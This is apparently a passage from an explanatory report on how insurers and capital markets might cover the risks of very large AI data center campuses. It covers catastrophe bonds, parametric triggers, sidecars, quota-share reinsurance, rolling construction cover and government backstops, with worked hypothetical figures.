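Singh reports that insurers are considering bonds of up to $1 billion to cover one data center or a group of them, mainly against severe natural disasters. Even a $1 billion bond would make little difference at the largest sites. On a $25 billion project that already has $8.5 billion of cover, it would lower the uninsured share from 66% to 62%.

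### Paying for damage or for measured wind

The bond in the example pays based on the actual loss, so adjusters first have to work out the cost of the damage, which could take many months on a campus full of specialized equipment. A bond with a parametric trigger pays a fixed amount based on a measurement, such as wind speed or hailstone size. The money can arrive within weeks, and investors don't have to check the owner's repair bills.

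A parametric bond's payment may not match the damage. Suppose the campus has a wind sensor at each of its five buildings, and the bond pays $500 million if any sensor records a gust of 136 to 165 miles per hour and $1 billion if any records a stronger gust. The table compares this bond with the loss-based bond in three invented tornadoes.

| Path of the tornado | Highest recorded gust | Damage | Loss-based bond pays | Parametric bond pays |
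|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across two buildings and their sensors | 150 mph | $3 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Between the sensors | 115 mph | $3.5 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| Over one sensor at the edge of the site | 170 mph | $300 million | nothing | $1 billion |

The insurer would be $1 billion short if a tornado missed the sensors, but would receive $1 billion for a loss too small to reach the bond's layer if one clipped the edge of the site. Insurers call this mismatch between payout and loss basis risk. More sensors would reduce it, though a tornado can destroy a sensor before the strongest gust arrives. The official EF rating is an imperfect substitute for sensor readings because surveyors infer it from the damage. Hail poses a similar problem because two storms with equally large hailstones can do very different amounts of damage to a roof.

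Parametric cover may be more useful for events that cause no physical damage. Hamish Ravindran of the broker Howden called outages "a huge uninsured gap" and said that in 18 months of searching he had found only three insurers that came close to a solution, according to The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac* (2026). A parametric policy could pay a fixed sum for each hour without power, whether or not any equipment was damaged. Insurers are developing such policies, mainly for companies that rent data center space to many customers.

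Evans (2026), in *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*, describes a parametric policy for another uninsured delay, a government moratorium on construction. A moratorium is a convenient trigger because everyone can see whether a government has imposed one. Neither kind of policy would help pay to rebuild a campus after a tornado.

### Sidecars

A sidecar lets investors put up capital and take a quota share of the premiums and claims on a chosen group of an insurer's policies. The Standard's *HK's first insurance-linked securities to back mainland wind farms 'go global'* describes one of the smaller examples, a $12 million sidecar for Chinese offshore wind farms.

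Suppose investors put $1 billion into a sidecar that takes 25% of an insurer's data center policies. The insurer collects $800 million in premiums, so the sidecar gets $200 million. It pays $50 million toward the insurer's running costs and $40 million for its share of ordinary claims. That leaves $110 million, and the $1 billion earns another $40 million in safe investments, for a 15% return.

If a tornado then costs the insurer $2 billion, the sidecar pays $500 million of it and the investors lose 35% for the year. If this happens in one year out of twenty, their average annual return is 12.5%.

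Sidecar investors usually share whatever losses the policies cover, including fire damage and lost income. A sidecar can therefore cover risks that a catastrophe bond would leave out, but its investors have to trust the insurer to choose customers and handle claims well.

Euler ILS Partners, an investment firm that former Credit Suisse managers bought from the bank in 2024, is planning a data center sidecar of about $1 billion. Its chief investment officer, Niklaus Hilti, expects returns above 15%, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk*. Hilti's team raised a vehicle for a similar purpose after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, when rig owners couldn't find enough insurance. The vehicle backed an insurer's policies on about 200 rigs and returned 18% to 24% during its two years.

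The rig vehicle shows that investors will fund unusual industrial risks if the price is high enough. It is weaker evidence that they will profit from insuring data centers, because two good years are a short record for judging the risk of rare disasters, and a loss at one $20 billion campus could be far larger than a loss at one of 200 rigs. Hilti also said the team returns investors' money and leaves once insurers no longer need it, so an owner with a 20-year loan would want to know who would provide cover after that.

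### Zurich's quota share

On August 6, Zurich (2026) announced a new quota share reinsurance contract for its data center construction business, with up to $1 billion of "risk capacity". The reinsurers share in policies Zurich sells worldwide. Because the contract is for construction, it doesn't add to the cover available for finished campuses.

Zurich didn't name the reinsurers or disclose the percentage they take, so it isn't publicly known whether ILS investors bear any of the risk. Zurich also didn't specify whether the $1 billion applies to each project or to all of them together. Zurich has covered more than 500 data center projects worth over $350 billion in five years, according to Zurich North America's *Zurich shares firsthand insights in 'Data center risks right now'* (2026), so $1 billion for all projects together would be a small addition.

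A quota share lets an insurer sell a larger limit without keeping more risk:

largest limit = amount the insurer will keep ÷ (1 − share reinsured).

An insurer willing to bear up to $250 million of loss at one site can sell a $250 million limit without reinsurance. If reinsurers take 60% of each policy, it can sell $625 million. If they take 80%, it can sell $1.25 billion, of which the reinsurers bear $1 billion. The owner gains only if those reinsurers still have room under their own caps for the site. If they already cover the campus through other insurers, the new contract may only move their capacity from one policy to another.

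Zurich had ample capital when it signed the contract, with 2.66 times what the Swiss solvency test requires. It did the deal to grow in a business where single projects are very large, which fits the view that concentration restricts cover more than a general lack of money does. *Zurich gets $1bn reinsurance protection for data centres* (Jain, 2026) lists the deal as one of three new quota shares that increase Zurich's capacity in growth areas. The added capacity evidently wasn't enough, because a day later Intelligent Insurer's *Zurich explores teaming up with others to meet data centre demand* reported that Zurich was also considering consortia with other insurers.

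### Closed deals and proposals

As of early December 2026, no catastrophe bond or sidecar dedicated to data centers appears to have closed. Kelly Kinzer, Zurich's global head of construction, said in June that products for passing data center risk to a broad group of investors did not yet exist in any meaningful form, according to Life Insurance International. In September, Swiss Re Institute still described work on such bonds and sidecars as "prospective".

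Zurich has issued a $150 million catastrophe bond, Turicum Re, that covers hurricanes, other named storms and earthquakes across its US business (Gallin (2026), in *Zurich reveals cat reinsurance towers, separates US peak perils protection*). The bond might help pay for hurricane damage to a data center that Zurich insures, but it wouldn't cover damage from an ordinary Texas tornado, which isn't a named storm.

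| Deal | Size | Do outside investors take part? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich's quota share | Up to $1 billion | Not disclosed | Signed |
| Turicum Re bond | $150 million | Yes | Closed, but not specific to data centers |
| Euler's sidecar | About $1 billion | Yes | Planned |
| First data center catastrophe bond | Up to $1 billion | Yes | Under discussion |
| Marsh's Stratus exchange | $10 billion | Marsh hopes so | Announced in August |

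Evans (2026) reported the plan for Stratus in *Marsh to bring alternative capital into data centre risks*. Stratus's $10 billion would be more than the largest insurance packages so far, but that figure is an advertised total, like the limits of brokers' other facilities.

Joe Peiser of Aon told Bloomberg that the first data center catastrophe bond should appear within 12 months and would pass on risk from a reinsurer's portfolio. newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών*, a Greek report from 2026, puts the wait at 12 to 18 months if the models improve. Such plans often fail. Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby worked on four or five sidecars for liability insurance in one year, and only two reached investors, according to Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026).

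### Why investors hesitate

In September 2026, Swiss Re said that the data center opportunity for ILS investors must be "effective in terms of the economics" (Evans, 2026, *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective*). The example bond shows why that is hard, because it costs $30 million a year for an expected loss of $200,000. Conventional cover for the same $1 billion would cost about $7.6 million if insurers set aside 10% of the limit and need an 8% return, as in the earlier calculations.

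Most of the difference arises because the trust has to hold the full $1 billion, while an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. The bond becomes cheaper only if insurers would otherwise have to set aside more than about $400 million. That could happen where they already cover several campuses in the path of the same storms. A bond therefore makes the most sense in places such as Abilene, where campuses are concentrated, and much less sense for an isolated campus that insurers are willing to cover.

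Investors also have to be able to estimate the risk. Newmoney reports that they can model hurricanes and earthquakes fairly well, while fire, water damage, power cuts and lost income are harder to price. The risk of fire, unlike the weather, also depends on how well the owner maintains the batteries and trains the welders, which a bondholder can't easily check.

Howden argues that capital markets are well suited to the natural-catastrophe part of data center risk (Willard (2026), in *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*). This suggests that insurers and capital markets could split the risk. At the hypothetical campus, the worst fire worth planning for would cost $2 billion and the worst storm $2.5 billion. Insurers could cover the first $2 billion of either loss, so bonds would be needed only for the last $500 million of the storm loss.

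Even storm risk is hard for investors to diversify. The catastrophe bond market is worth about $66 billion, according to newmoney, so a $25 billion campus equals 38% of it. If investors put no more than 2% of their money into any one site, they could provide about $1.3 billion for it. Many investors in insurance-linked securities already bear the risk of storm damage to houses. A Texas tornado bond might diversify their holdings, but a hurricane that struck both campuses and suburbs in Texas would cause them losses on both.

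Willard (2026) reported on December 1, in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*, that ILS leaders at a recent AM Best webinar thought their investors could absorb data center risk but said pricing and concentration were still difficulties. Adderley thinks ILS investors might provide up to half of the protection. That seems optimistic for a large campus, because half of an $8.5 billion package would be $4.25 billion, more than four times the largest bond under discussion.

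According to Life Insurance International, one attraction for investors is that they would bear only the risk of physical damage, not the risk that the data center fails to make money. That is mostly true of a storm bond. But if the bond pays according to actual loss, the payout depends partly on the price of replacement GPUs, which depends on demand for AI. A sidecar that covers lost rent would expose investors more to the data center's business.

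### Cover that moves to the next building

Owners can also use existing capacity more efficiently by changing when it applies. On a campus built in phases, a builders' risk policy can stop covering each building when the contractor finishes it and then cover the next one. An operational policy or the owner's own money then covers the finished building.

Suppose contractors put up the five $2 billion buildings on the hypothetical campus one after another, under a builders' risk policy with a $2.5 billion limit.

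| Building under construction | Value insured if finished buildings stay on the policy | Share the limit covers | Value insured if cover rolls forward | Share the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 billion | 100% | $2 billion | 100% |
| Third | $6 billion | 42% | $2 billion | 100% |
| Fifth | $10 billion | 25% | $2 billion | 100% |

With rolling cover, one $2.5 billion limit protects $10 billion of construction over the life of the project. If the contractor works on two buildings at once, $4 billion is under construction and the limit covers 63% of it.

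Finished buildings still need protection. By the time the fifth building is under way, the operational policy covers $8 billion of property. If the same insurers sell both policies, they will count both toward their caps on the site. Rolling cover helps most when different insurers cover the finished buildings, or when a hyperscaler is willing to bear that risk itself.

A policy that stays with a building after handover can use capacity for longer. Aon launched a facility in Asia on December 1 that offers up to $1 billion for construction and continues through the first year of operation (Aon, 2026). This avoids a gap in cover at handover, but if one limit had to cover the whole campus, a finished building would still be using it while the next one was under construction.

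### A government backstop

A government could also promise to pay the part of a loss that private insurers won't cover. The United States has done this for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers claims from people harmed by a nuclear accident. Plant operators buy liability insurance from a private pool. If claims exceed that insurance, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, and the federal government is the final backstop, as Swiss Re Institute explains. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after insurers had begun to exclude terrorism following the September 11 attacks. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and in return the government pays most of their losses above a deductible after a large attack.

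Neither law is a close precedent for a tornado at a data center. Price-Anderson covers harm to other people, not damage to the power plant. American nuclear operators insure against that damage through their own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is a better model for a campus. If the owners of forty campuses agreed to pay up to $100 million per campus after a disaster at any of them, they would have $4 billion without taxpayer help. But if five hyperscalers owned eight campuses each, the one that suffered the disaster would pay a fifth of its own claim.

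The best economic argument for federal cover is that a government can wait decades to recover a loss and doesn't need to set capital aside. In the storm simulation, a federal layer for losses between $5 billion and $10 billion would cost an average of $250,000 a year per campus, or $10 million a year for forty campuses. Private investors would charge many times as much. Federal cover might also satisfy lenders that require insurance for a campus's full value, and it could cover sites worth more than insurers worldwide will insure.

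The low average cost also weakens the case for a federal promise. If the largest losses are that rare, a hyperscaler can bear the risk itself, and a lender can charge a little more interest. A federal promise would mainly benefit some of the world's richest companies and their lenders. If the promise were cheap, developers would have less reason to avoid tornado country or pay for stronger buildings.

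Swiss Re Institute opposes government cover for now. It considers AI data centers "fundamentally insurable through private-market solutions" and would reserve public money for systemic risks such as pandemics, terrorism and cyber catastrophes. As a reinsurer, Swiss Re has a commercial reason to keep the government out of a growing market, though a government backstop for the most extreme losses would also protect reinsurers. The institute cites no formal proposal for a federal data center backstop, and it is unclear whether anyone has made one.

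The institute's distinction depends more on the cause of the loss than on the value of the campus. A tornado that destroyed one $50 billion site would cause a very large private loss. A cyberattack that shut down campuses across the country, along with the hospitals and banks that rely on them, would be much closer to the risks governments already share. The terrorism law may already apply to some attacks on data centers if the owner has bought terrorism cover.
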